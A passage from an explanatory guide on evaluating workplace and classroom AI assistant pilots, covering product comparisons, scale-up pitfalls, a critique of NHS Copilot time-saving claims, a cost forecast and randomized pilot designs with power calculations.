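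Frequent surveys can also track changes. The directorate could follow the teachers who answered every survey and see whether they used the product less over time, as teachers in the English trial of Aila did. Suppose reports of bad Icelandic from Claude users fell by half just after an update to Claude, while reports from Gemini users stayed level. The update would be a likely explanation, especially if the Claude users still used it as much as before. A slow decline in reports over six months would be harder to interpret, because teachers might have learned to avoid requests that went wrong.

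### How to separate product from school level

The simplest solution is to use both products at each level and assign them to teachers at random. With the same number of licenses, 150 lower-school teachers could have had Gemini and 150 Claude, and 130 upper-school teachers could have had each. The directorate could then have compared the products among similar teachers and seen whether the results differed between levels. It would have needed to prepare training, support and privacy checks for both products in both kinds of school.

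If each level already has its own product, the groups can swap. Suppose that B is really better by an hour, as in the last row of the table of explanations, and that all teachers save an extra half hour in the second term because they have more practice:

| | First term | Second term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower schools | 3 (with A) | 4.5 (with B) | +1.5 |
| Upper schools | 2 (with B) | 1.5 (with A) | −0.5 |

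Lower-school teachers gain from both the better product and the extra practice. In the upper schools the worse product outweighs the practice. Half the difference between the two changes gives B's advantage:

(1.5 − (−0.5)) ÷ 2 = 1

This works only if the second term adds the same amount at both levels and B has the same advantage at both. A proper crossover trial randomizes the order in which each teacher uses the products, so the analyst can compare them separately at each level. Even then, using the first product can affect results with the second. A teacher who made worksheets with A in the fall may reuse them in the spring, and the analyst would then attribute the time saved to B.

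Testing both products on the same tasks is cheaper and does not require any teacher to change products. The directorate could collect 50 real requests from lower-school teachers and 50 from upper-school teachers, then give all 100 to both products on the same day. Teachers from the relevant level would mark the answers without knowing which product wrote them. This would fairly compare the products' accuracy, Icelandic and suitability for the pupils' age, but it would not show how much time either product saves in a normal week.

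### Two medical scribes in one population

A trial at UCLA Health, a hospital system in Los Angeles, directly compared two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and a rival called Nabla. The hospital recruited 313 outpatient physicians through emails and referrals from department leaders, and 238 qualified, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an early version of the study. Researchers led by Paul Lukac randomly assigned those 238 to DAX, Nabla or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. They kept the three groups similar in time spent on notes, level of burnout and number of days a week seeing patients.

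*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* gives the results for each scribe compared with usual care, with 95% intervals:

| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and work environment score, 10 to 50 (higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 (lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
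| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 (lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Subtracting one time estimate from the other gives −9.5 − (−1.7) = −7.8, so physicians with Nabla spent about 7.8% less time per note than those with DAX. The calculation is the same as in an anchored comparison, but here all the physicians came from one population and were randomly assigned to a product. The interval for the difference runs from −15.5% to −0.1%, so the evidence that Nabla is faster is not strong.

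The exhaustion estimates for DAX and Nabla differ by only 0.09 points on a four-point scale. That difference is no basis for preferring DAX or concluding that only DAX helps, even though DAX's interval excludes zero and Nabla's just includes it. Physicians also rated clinically significant inaccuracies as about equally common with the two products.

A pilot without a control group could also overstate how much time a scribe saves. With Nabla, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But it also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, whose physicians had no scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla, but subtracting the control group's 18 seconds leaves a saving of 23 seconds.

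The physicians came from 14 specialties. If UCLA had given Nabla to psychiatrists and DAX to surgeons, it would have had the same problem as Iceland, and the 7.8% could have reflected the kinds of notes each specialty writes.

A hospital might also want to compare Nabla with Abridge, the scribe in the University of Wisconsin trial that Afshar and Baumann described. Both trials had a group that worked as usual, so an anchored comparison is possible. Wisconsin practitioners with Abridge spent about 20 minutes less per day on notes. At UCLA, physicians with Nabla reduced their time per note by 23 seconds more than the control group did, or just under six minutes a day for a physician who writes 15 notes. Abridge appears to save more than three times as much. But practitioners in Wisconsin may have written longer notes or used their scribe for more of their appointments, and the two measures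 of time on notes may not cover the same work. Before choosing Abridge for this reason, the hospital would need to check those differences or try both scribes on its own staff.

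## Predicting the effect of a full rollout

From a lottery across all 1,000 staff of the invented department, we would estimate that a full rollout of the assistant adds 600 reports a month. That estimate could be wrong, because only half the staff had the assistant during the pilot and some things work differently when everyone has it.

For example, directors may have to approve every report but have time to read only 10,750 a month. The department finishes 10,400 reports a month without the assistant and 10,700 during the pilot, which is still below the limit, so the pilot correctly measures a gain of 300. In a full rollout, staff would draft 11,000 reports a month but directors could approve only 10,750, so the second 500 licenses would add 50 reports instead of 300.

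Spillovers can also make a pilot misleading. Any gain that came from taking over colleagues' work disappears once everyone has the tool. But a full rollout can bring larger gains than a pilot. Workers in Microsoft's trial of Copilot spent as long in meetings as before, perhaps because few of their close coworkers had the tool. A team whose members all trust the automatic notes could agree to send one person to a meeting instead of four.

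Novelty can also inflate early results. Teachers used Aila less as the English trial went on, so a ten-week average may overstate the time they would save in a year. Other programs have run into further problems when they expanded, including several that had been tested in randomized trials.

### The people who come later

The American company Opower mails households reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggest ways to save. Utilities tested the reports by sending them to randomly chosen customers. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) compared 111 of these trials, which involved 8.6 million households. The reports cut electricity use by 1.7% in the first ten trials and by 1.31% on average across all 111.

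Allcott also tested whether an analyst could have predicted this. He had data on about 508,000 households in the first ten trials, including home size and whether they had electric heating. He used these data to predict the average saving in the next 101 trials, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. In a national program, an error of that size would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

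Many utilities first sent home energy reports to customers who used a lot of electricity, because they had more to cut, and later expanded to others. The utilities that signed up early also tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more. A ministry does much the same when it gives its first AI assistant licenses to officials who write all day, and the first hospitals to volunteer for a pilot may be the ones with the best IT departments. Ten pilots in such places can find similar effects and still overstate the effect elsewhere.

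Later users can also gain more, as the lower-rated agents at Alibaba would have done if the company had started with its best.

In Allcott's Opower data, randomized trials from other places still predicted a site's savings better than a non-randomized comparison at the site itself. Randomization removes the bias from who gets the tool within a pilot, but not the bias from where the pilot takes place.

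### The people who deliver the program

In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would fund schools to hire extra teachers on short contracts. Earlier trials in several countries had found that such teachers raised test scores cheaply. Before expanding the program, Kenya tested who should run it. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes the randomized trial, which covered 192 public primary schools. The charity World Vision managed a contract teacher in 64 schools, the government managed one in another 64, and the other 64 got no extra teacher.

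Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 57th percentile. In the government's schools the effect was indistinguishable from zero, although the contracts were the same. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap.

Government teachers waited longer for their pay, and their schools got fewer monitoring visits. The prospect of thousands of contract teachers also led the national teachers' union to campaign for permanent jobs and union wages for them. A small charity program would hardly have provoked such a campaign. Bold and colleagues think the campaign weakened the contract teachers' belief that keeping their jobs depended on their performance.

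The trial began in June 2010, and in October, before the results were available, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The largest gains in the trial, about 0.4 standard deviations, came from combining higher pay with training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers. This estimate comes from only a few schools, and the national program did not include that combination.

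AI pilots often benefit in a similar way from the people who run them. A small team that believes in the project answers questions within the hour, and the supplier sends its own trainers. After a rollout, the same questions go to a general IT help desk. Allcott describes the same problem in medicine. Two large trials in the 1990s of surgery to clear a neck artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it effective, but death rates were higher at hospitals that had not taken part.

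A full rollout sometimes needs more skilled people than are available. In the late 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young pupils to classes of different sizes, and those in classes of 13 to 17 scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in classes of 22 to 25. In 1996 California began paying schools to cut classes in the first years of school from about 30 pupils to 20. Tennessee's experiment had needed only a few extra teachers, but California's schools had to hire more than 20,000 within a few years. The share of teachers in those grades without full credentials rose from about 2% to more than 12%. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin later found that smaller classes raised scores in California, but the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset part of the gain.

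An AI rollout needs trainers. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, requires staff to complete a 90-minute session before they get Copilot, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. NHS England planned to give Copilot to 505,000 staff between June and October 2026. Teaching that many people in groups of 20 would take about 25,000 sessions, or roughly 300 every working day for four months. A recorded video would be far cheaper, but staff would then not get the same training as the pilot participants.

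Delivery staff can also change who benefits. In 2008 researchers in Bangladesh offered poor rural households about $8.50, roughly the price of a bus ticket, if someone went to find work elsewhere during the hungry season before the harvest. The offer led an extra 22% of households to send a migrant, and those families ate better. The charity Evidence Action expanded the idea into a loan program called No Lean Season. Its 2017 randomized trial of the larger program found no increase in migration or income, and the charity closed the program in 2019.

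Research found that the failure was largely due to loan officers steering offers toward people who would have migrated anyway. Such people are easy to find and likely to accept. Setting a target for active users gives an institution's managers an incentive to do the same. They can meet the target fastest by giving licenses to staff who already use a free chatbot every day, but those staff may gain the least from a second one.

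### Which results get published

A rollout can also have a smaller effect than expected because the published evidence overstated it. A nudge is a small change in how people meet a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American nudge units, which test such changes for governments. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

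DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of this gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. For example, government units often have to send letters when an academic team could talk to people in person.

Selective publication exaggerates effects more when trials are small. Suppose a nudge raises sign-ups by 2 points, and a trial is so small that its standard error is 3 points. The result is statistically significant only if the estimate reaches about 5.9 points (1.96 × 3). If journals print only significant gains, every published estimate will be at least about three times the true effect, even though each trial was fair.

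Suppliers of AI assistants have little reason to publicize a pilot that went badly. An institution can get a better forecast by asking people who have already run a rollout. In a working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) asked academics and practitioners to predict nudge units' results. Most guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges were almost exactly right on average.

### Programs that kept working

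Some programs remain effective when they expand. The City University of New York runs a program called ASAP at its two-year colleges. It requires full-time study and provides free transit cards, help with tuition and an adviser with few other students. In a randomized trial, 40% of students in the program graduated within three years, compared with 22% of the control group. Three colleges in Ohio then ran their own versions, and in a second randomized trial the figures were 35% and 19%. The effect was 18 percentage points in New York and 16 in Ohio, even though different people ran the programs. New York meanwhile expanded ASAP to about 25,000 students a year.

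The Ohio colleges had help from New York and copied the expensive parts, including the advisers. The program therefore changed less than California's did when the state hired whomever it could find. Opower's reports were even easier to copy, since they are computer-generated and mailed. Their average effect shrank, but there was a saving in all 111 trials, ranging from 0.50% to 2.63%. Bold and colleagues cite mass deworming of schoolchildren as another program that governments have managed to expand.

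An AI assistant's software is easy to copy because it is the same on every laptop, but a team's training, checking and habits are harder to copy.

### NHS England's 43 minutes

In October 2025 the British government announced in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* that Copilot could save each NHS staff member 43 minutes a day, and that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. These figures are inconsistent. The announcement bases its estimate of cost savings on 100,000 users. If each of them saved 43 minutes every working day, the total would be about 1.5 million hours a month, nearly four times the announced figure.

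The announcement breaks the 400,000 hours into parts. It says Copilot could save 83,333 hours of note-taking, 271,000 hours by summarizing long email chains, and another 13,200 hours that it does not explain. These add up to about 368,000. It also says that the NHS holds over a million Teams meetings and sends more than 10.3 million emails each month. Dividing the hours by these counts shows how someone may have arrived at them:

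83,333 hours × 60 ÷ 1,000,000 meetings = 5 minutes per meeting

271,000 hours × 60 ÷ 10,300,000 emails ≈ 1.6 minutes per email

The first result is so exact that the calculation probably assumed a flat saving of five minutes for every meeting in the NHS. But many meetings have no note-taker, and 100,000 users would not attend every meeting. An average saving of 1.6 minutes per email is also high, since many emails are only a line long. The announcement's third conversion, from 43 minutes a day to five weeks a year, is correct only if staff work all 260 weekdays. After accounting for vacations and public holidays, the saving would be closer to four weeks.

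The 43-minute figure has a weaker basis than the size of the pilot suggests. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* relays a story in the magazine Private Eye, which used a freedom of information request to trace the figure. It reportedly came from 86 case studies (or 69, according to another passage in the same document) that the participating organizations nominated as successes. The pilot had more than 30,000 participants, so there was fewer than one case study for every 300 of them. The consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot projects, wrote the report. The report also gives savings of 33 minutes a day and four hours a month.

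If 100,000 users each saved four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day, the total would be 400,000 hours. Office Watch points out that HMRC also arrived at 12 minutes a day. HMRC allocated 3,000 licenses at random, and participants reported saving 2% to 3% of their week, or about an hour, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. HMRC adjusted this figure for uneven use and for who answered the survey.

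Because allocation was random, HMRC's estimate did not depend on who volunteered, so it is a better guide to ordinary staff than nominated successes are. But participants still estimated their own savings, and tax officials do different work from ward clerks, so the two figures could agree by coincidence.

When NHS England announced the larger purchase in June 2026, it repeated the figure of 43 minutes a day and said a full rollout could save millions of hours a month. For 505,000 staff, saving 43 minutes a day would total about 7.6 million hours a month, almost four times the roughly 2 million hours from saving four hours each per month. Both totals are consistent with "millions of hours".

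### Northern Ireland's rollout

On May 6, 2026, Northern Ireland's education minister announced that teachers would get AI tools and training, according to the Department of Education's *Givan announces roll out of AI tools and training* (2026). 4NI's *Multi-Million Pound AI Investment to Transform NI Classrooms* (2026) reports that the plan is to give every member of the teaching staff a license, at a cost of £10.7 million, mainly to reduce workload. The tools are Copilot and Gemini. Principals were to get them first, in June, according to the minister's reply to Assembly member Patsy McGlone's written question, *AQW 48102/22-27* (2026).

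The Education Authority, which runs the rollout, cites one study of Copilot, according to *AI in NI schools* (2026), an article on the Northern Irish politics blog Slugger O'Toole. The article objects that the study was funded by the supplier and measured participants' beliefs rather than pupils' learning. The study, *Trailblazing NI GenAI in Education*, gave 84 teachers and ten other education professionals training sessions and access to Copilot, then surveyed them. It describes itself as a proof of concept. It is useful as one because it tested Copilot on the region's unusual school computer network, but it is poor evidence of how much time an average teacher will save. The authority had also run the Gemini pilot in which 100 teachers reported saving about ten hours a week.

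The English trials of ChatGPT and Aila suggest a smaller saving. Teachers with Aila spent 49 minutes less per week on planning, about a twelfth of a ten-hour weekly saving. Over a school year of 39 weeks, that is 32 hours. Northern Ireland has roughly 20,000 teachers, so the program costs about £535 for each. If the money covers one year and an hour of a teacher's time costs £30, those 32 hours would be worth £960, and the program would pay for itself even with the smaller saving.

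But the English figure is for a different tool and doesn't measure the effect on pupils, whose motivation fell in the Turkish trial of an assistant for teachers. The minister plans a separate pilot of AI tools for up to 2,000 pupils in Years 12 and 14, when they take their main exams. It will evaluate impact and feasibility, according to Patsy McGlone's *AQW 48470/22-27* (2026). That pilot will not show how pupils are affected when only their teachers use AI, as in the rollout.

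### A forecast for 100,000 staff

An institution can forecast more honestly by multiplying several numbers together than by scaling up one headline saving. This example covers the first year for an organization that buys an assistant for 100,000 office staff, and it assumes 44 working weeks.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who use it | 40% | 60% | 80% | Usage in British and Microsoft trials |
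| Days of use per user per year | 70 | 100 | 130 | Middle from the Department for Business and Trade, others assumed |
| Minutes saved per day of use | 12 | 40 | 60 | Derived from Microsoft's logs and HMRC's survey |
| Share of saved time turned into output | 25% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Colleagues' checking, as a share of time saved | 20% | 12.5% | 5% | Assumed |
| Training per license | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | HMRC's requirement |
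| Value of an hour of work | £25 | £25 | £25 | Assumed |
| Cost of a license for a year | £240 | £240 | £240 | Derived from the NHS deal |

The share of people who use an assistant depends on how much support they get and on how use is counted. In Microsoft's trial, weekly use fell to about 37%. At Accenture, 89% of a heavily supported group used Copilot each month, according to The Next Web, but few institutions can offer that much support to everyone.

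The minutes saved per day of use are the hardest input to find, because most studies report an average over all working days. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of license holders used Copilot each week, on an average of 2.3 days, which is about 1.5 days of use per license. If HMRC's staff used it as often, the hour a week they saved would equal 40 minutes per day of use. The low and high figures use the two measures of email time from Microsoft's randomized trial, 12 and 77 minutes a week, and assume about one day of use a week per license. The high case lowers 77 to 60 because when people use a tool more often, it probably helps them less on the added days.

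DWP's estimate of 19 minutes does not belong in the chain because it is an average per task. The Government Digital Service's estimate of 26 minutes a day is useful only as a check on the high case.

Checking here means the time managers and colleagues spend finding and fixing errors in AI drafts. It excludes the time users spend on their own corrections, which should already be subtracted from the minutes they save. The annual license price per person is £120 million divided by 505,000 staff, assuming the NHS deal covers one year.

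The middle case works out like this:

days of use = 100,000 × 0.60 × 100 = 6 million

time saved = 6 million × 40 ÷ 60 = 4 million hours

turned into output = 4 million × 0.50 = 2 million hours

checking = 4 million × 0.125 = 0.5 million hours

training = 100,000 × 1.5 = 0.15 million hours

net gain = 2 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 1.35 million hours

net value = 1.35 million × £25 − £24 million for licenses ≈ £10 million

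| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, before deductions (hours) | 560,000 | 4 million | 10.4 million |
| The same per license per working day | 1.5 minutes | 11 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Net gain (hours) | −122,000 | 1.35 million | 7.65 million |
| Net value after paying for licenses | −£27 million | £10 million | £167 million |

Multiplying 43 minutes a day by 100,000 staff and 220 working days gives nearly 16 million hours, worth about £394 million. That is almost twelve times the net gain in the middle case. Even the high case saves 28 minutes per working day before deductions, close to the saving civil servants reported in the cross-government trial.

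The low case assumes that every input turns out badly, and the high case assumes that every input turns out well. Either outcome is unlikely unless the inputs depend on each other, so the two cases are not the ends of a confidence interval. The inputs may depend on each other to some extent, because people use a tool more when it saves them more time.

To see which input matters most, we can start from the middle case and change one input at a time to its low or high value:

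| Input changed | Net value with the low input | Net value with the high input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of saved time turned into output | −£15 million | £40 million | £55 million |
| Minutes saved per day of use | −£17 million | £29 million | £45 million |
| Share of staff who use it | −£3 million | £22 million | £25 million |
| Days of use | −£2 million | £21 million | £23 million |
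| Checking | £2 million | £17 million | £15 million |

The estimate depends heavily on the share of saved time that becomes output. Pilots rarely measure this share, and it has the least evidence of any input. In the middle case, the purchase breaks even if about 40% of the saved time becomes useful work. An institution that does not know how its staff will use an extra 11 minutes a day has little reason to assume that 80% of that time will become useful work.

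License prices and training matter less here. If the NHS deal covers three years instead of one, a license costs about £80 a year and the middle case rises to £26 million. Training costs less than £4 million of staff time, so cutting it would be a mistake if that lowered use even slightly.

The forecast values only output. It leaves out the benefit to staff who use the saved time to avoid staying late, which an institution that wants to reduce workload, as Northern Ireland does, should count separately. It also leaves out harms to the public, which could outweigh all the hours saved.

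### When the model improves

By the time an institution has run a pilot, written the report and signed a contract, the assistant may be running on a much better model. The cross-government trial ended in December 2024, and Office Watch notes that AI tools were very different then. An old pilot's results can be too pessimistic, because a newer model may make fewer errors, which reduces checking, and may handle tasks that the old one could not. The early Copilot users at the Department for Business and Trade who made bad slides and worked slowly on spreadsheets were using 2024 software. Even the direction of an effect can change, as METR's two studies of developers suggest.

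It would be natural to conclude that a pilot's result is a minimum and that a rollout can only do better. But the tools that staff would use without the purchase are improving too. These invented figures show how long an official takes to write a report with each kind of help:

| | Year of the pilot | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Free chatbot | 100 minutes | 60 minutes |
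| Licensed assistant | 80 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Assistant's saving over no AI | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Assistant's saving over the free chatbot | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

The old pilot understates how much the assistant saves compared with using no AI, but overstates what the institution gains by paying for it. The NHS, for example, said in its October 2025 announcement that Copilot Chat, a more basic version, was available across the whole NHS at no additional cost, so the value of a full Copilot license there is what it adds to the free version.

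Better models can also worsen bottlenecks, because officials draft more but directors read no faster. And when errors become rare, people may stop looking for them, so each remaining error is more likely to reach the public.

A pilot's findings on error rates and minutes saved per task depend directly on the model, so they go out of date faster than findings that depend more on the institution, such as how many reports a director can read, how many staff ignore a new tool and how long training takes. An evaluator can therefore keep the institutional findings in the forecast and measure error rates and time saved again, for instance by giving the pilot's tasks to the current version of the assistant and to the best free alternative.

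In the middle case for 100,000 staff, suppose such a test suggests that the assistant now saves 60 minutes per day of use instead of 40, and that checking has fallen to 5% of the time saved. The net value rises from £10 million to £40 million. If the test also shows that a free chatbot would save 45 of those 60 minutes, the license adds only 15 minutes, and buying it for everyone would lose about £11 million.

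## Designing a pilot that can show cause and effect

The forecast for 100,000 staff relied on guesses because few pilots collect the data it required. A manager who has not yet given out licenses can run a more informative pilot at little extra cost, since licenses, training and surveys cost about the same whether or not the manager picks at random who goes first. But the manager has to make a few decisions before anyone gets the tool.

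### Choosing the question and the outcome

The first thing to settle is which result would change the decision. The director of the invented department might commit to buying the assistant for everyone if it adds at least 0.2 reports per person per month in October and November, counted from the filing system. This sets the outcome, the period and the threshold before anyone knows the result.

Without such a commitment, a pilot that measures 20 outcomes will probably produce at least one result that looks like a success. If the assistant had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The department can still report the other outcomes if it labels them as secondary.

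A trial in Sierra Leone in the fall of 2025 had a plan of this kind. Google and the organization Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers, in mathematics lessons. The plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, names a single main outcome, the score on a mathematics test at the end of the term, and sets out the calculations. It also committed the researchers to separate estimates for five areas of mathematics, such as algebra. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the researchers later dropped those estimates because the test had too few questions on each area. Because of their written commitment, they had to explain the change.

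### Measuring people before the draw

The next step is to collect baseline data from everyone who might get the tool. This should happen before the lottery, because people who have just lost may answer differently or not at all.

Testing students before a pilot starts lets researchers adjust for chance differences between the groups. In Sierra Leone, the students whose classrooms got Gemini happened to start 0.17 standard deviations behind the others in mathematics. Comparing only the final tests gave an effect of 0.216 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.48. Adjusting for the earlier scores gave 0.258, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488, but left out about 200 students who had no earlier score. Fab AI had planned to treat both estimates as main results, and the first interval includes zero, so the evidence is somewhat less firm than it looks from the 0.258 in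 the headlines.

A baseline also reduces noise. If people's earlier results have a correlation of *r* with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier results multiplies the smallest effect a trial can detect by √(1 − *r*²). With a correlation of 0.7, this improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants.

Old records can serve as a baseline. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared how much results changed from their historical levels in classes with and without instructor-designed AI tools. Learning improved by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the tests were supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students could not get the tools to answer for them.

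### A lottery or a waiting list

When there are more volunteers than licenses, the simplest option is a lottery:

1. Invite people, and tell them that chance will decide who gets a license.
2. Collect the baseline from everyone who applies.
3. Sort the applicants by type of job and draw half of each type, so that the groups can't differ much in their work.
4. Ask winners and losers the same questions at the same time.
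5. Compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, including winners who never opened the tool.

Evaluators are most tempted to skip the last step, which is to keep lottery winners who ignore the tool in the analysis. These winners may be busier or less curious than those who use it, and evaluators can't tell which losers would have ignored it too. Dropping these winners brings back the selection bias that the lottery removed.

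The Department for Business and Trade chose some of its license holders at random, but it lost most of the benefit of random selection by building its comparison group from colleagues whom participants named. It could instead have surveyed a random sample of the staff not selected in the draw.

A lottery among volunteers shows the effect only on people who want the tool. Those who lose also have little reason to answer a survey about something they didn't get, and some will use another assistant instead.

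A randomized waiting list reduces the first of these problems with people who lose the draw, because everyone gets a license eventually and chance decides only who gets one first. The invented department used this design when it held a draw among 200 volunteers and had half of them wait until the new year. But the comparison ends when the second group starts, so a three-month wait can't show whether staff lose skills over two years. People who know they will get the assistant in January may also put off tedious reports in December, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

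### One team at a time

If a tool only makes sense for whole teams and the IT department can't set everyone up at once, the department can start the teams in waves and draw lots for the order. Evaluators call this a stepped-wedge design. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a proposal for a long study of an AI learning platform, includes it as a fallback if operational requirements limit randomization. Every school eventually gets the platform, which makes the study more feasible and makes it seem fairer to the people involved.

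Suppose the department's teams start in three waves, the assistant adds one report a month, and the workload peaks in November:

| Reports per person | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (starts in October) | 10 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Wave 2 (starts in November) | 10 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Wave 3 (starts in December) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Wave 1 improved by two reports between September and October, but the waiting teams improved by one, so the assistant added one. In November, the two waves with the assistant were again one report ahead of the wave without it. By December, no teams were still waiting to serve as a comparison, so the assistant's effect couldn't be separated from the season's.

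The analysis gets harder if people improve with practice. By November, wave 1 has had the assistant for two months and wave 2 for one. Some standard regressions compare teams that are just starting with teams that already have the assistant. If wave 1 is still improving, this comparison subtracts part of the assistant's benefit from the estimate. It is safer to compare each wave only with teams that are still waiting.

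Education Scotland's *Artificial intelligence tools in schools* (2026) describes a pilot that gives pupils Gemini in three local authorities from August 2026 to January 2027. Comparing those three authorities with the rest of the country would provide weak evidence, because three places can differ from the others in many ways. If the pilot expands, Scotland could get stronger evidence by having each new authority draw lots to decide which of its schools start first.

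### Encouraging some people when everyone has access

If everyone already has the assistant, the department can still randomly choose which staff to encourage to use it. Suppose it gives all 1,000 staff access, then randomly selects 500 and offers each a half-hour appointment to set up the assistant.

| | Encouraged | Not encouraged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who use the assistant | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
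| Reports per person per month | 10.8 | 10.6 | 0.2 |

The appointments changed the behavior of only 40% of people, so the difference in output has to be scaled up, as in the Illinois wellness study:

effect of use = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5

The estimate is correct only for staff who use the assistant because of the appointment. The volunteers in this department gain a whole report each, but this doesn't affect the estimate because they use the assistant with or without encouragement. A manager deciding whether to pay for more training needs the 0.5 estimate, while one deciding whether to cancel the licenses also needs to know how much the volunteers gain.

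The division depends on several assumptions:

- Chance decided who was encouraged, and the encouragement clearly changed use. If it had raised use by only five points, the division would multiply any error in the outcomes by 20.
- The encouragement affected output only through the assistant. If the appointment also included tips on writing shorter reports, and these added 0.1 reports for everyone who came or was invited, the calculation would give 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75.
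- Nobody stopped using the assistant because of the encouragement.
- Encouraged staff did not pass on what they learned to the others.

The estimated effect also depends on how a pilot defines use. In Sierra Leone, 69% of the students in Gemini classrooms had at least 12 hours of Guided Learning. Counting only those students as users raised the researchers' estimate from 0.258 to 0.380. But students who had eight or ten hours probably learned something too, and the calculation attributes their gains to the students who reached 12. The researchers also estimated an effect of 0.016 per hour, and at that rate 12 hours would have an effect of only about 0.19. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, Ghahramani (2026) used the 0.380 figure to credit students who met the 12-hour target with "roughly 1.8 to 2.5 years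 of progress". The 0.258 figure is a better guide for a ministry, because some classes will always fall short of the target.

### Swapping products

A crossover trial suits an institution choosing between two products. Iceland, for example, might have used one to compare Gemini and Claude. Each person uses both products in a random order, so lasting differences between people cancel out. If people's results in the two periods correlate at 0.7, a crossover with 84 people is as precise as an ordinary trial with 560.

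The main risk is still that using the first product affects results with the second. A crossover also compares the products only with each other, unless some people spend a period using neither.

A pilot in only one subject can give a misleading answer about the effects of an AI assistant. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some studied with ordinary online resources and no AI. The others used two variants of study mode, a version of ChatGPT for learning, and OpenAI balanced the variants across the subjects so that an easy exam could not favor either variant. Scores in microeconomics were about 15% higher with study mode, but the difference in neuroscience could have been due to chance.

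### How many people to include

Before starting, the manager should check that the pilot is big enough to detect an effect worth having. Suppose it has 560 people, about as many as the Icelandic pilot, in two groups of 280. Evaluators usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real. The smallest effect that meets this standard is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 280) ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

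The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Converting this into minutes requires knowing how much teachers' weekly planning time varies. If the standard deviation is 90 minutes, the pilot can detect a saving as small as about 21 minutes, so it could detect the 25-minute saving found in the English ChatGPT trial. If the standard deviation is three hours, the smallest detectable saving is 43 minutes, and the pilot would probably miss a saving of 25. The baseline data will show which standard deviation is closer to the real one.

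The design changes the answer a great deal. This table keeps the 560 teachers and the 90-minute spread, and assumes a correlation of 0.7 wherever earlier results help:

| Design | Smallest detectable effect | In minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover between two products | 0.09 | 8 |
| Lottery with a baseline | 0.17 | 15 |
| Lottery without a baseline | 0.24 | 21 |
| Lottery between whole schools, no baseline | 0.40 | 36 |
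| Encouragement that raises use by 40 points, no baseline | 0.59 | 53 |

Randomizing whole schools is expensive because teachers in the same school share a principal, a timetable and often their lesson plans. They therefore tell us less than the same number of unconnected teachers would. If each school has 20 teachers and a tenth of the variation in planning time is between schools, the sample needs to be larger by a factor of

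1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

If whole schools are randomized, the 560 teachers in 28 schools provide about as much information as 193 independent teachers. To detect a 21-minute difference again, the pilot would need about 1,620 teachers in 81 schools. Adding schools helps much more than adding teachers to the same schools. Randomizing whole schools can still be the better choice if teachers would otherwise share the tool or its worksheets with the comparison group.

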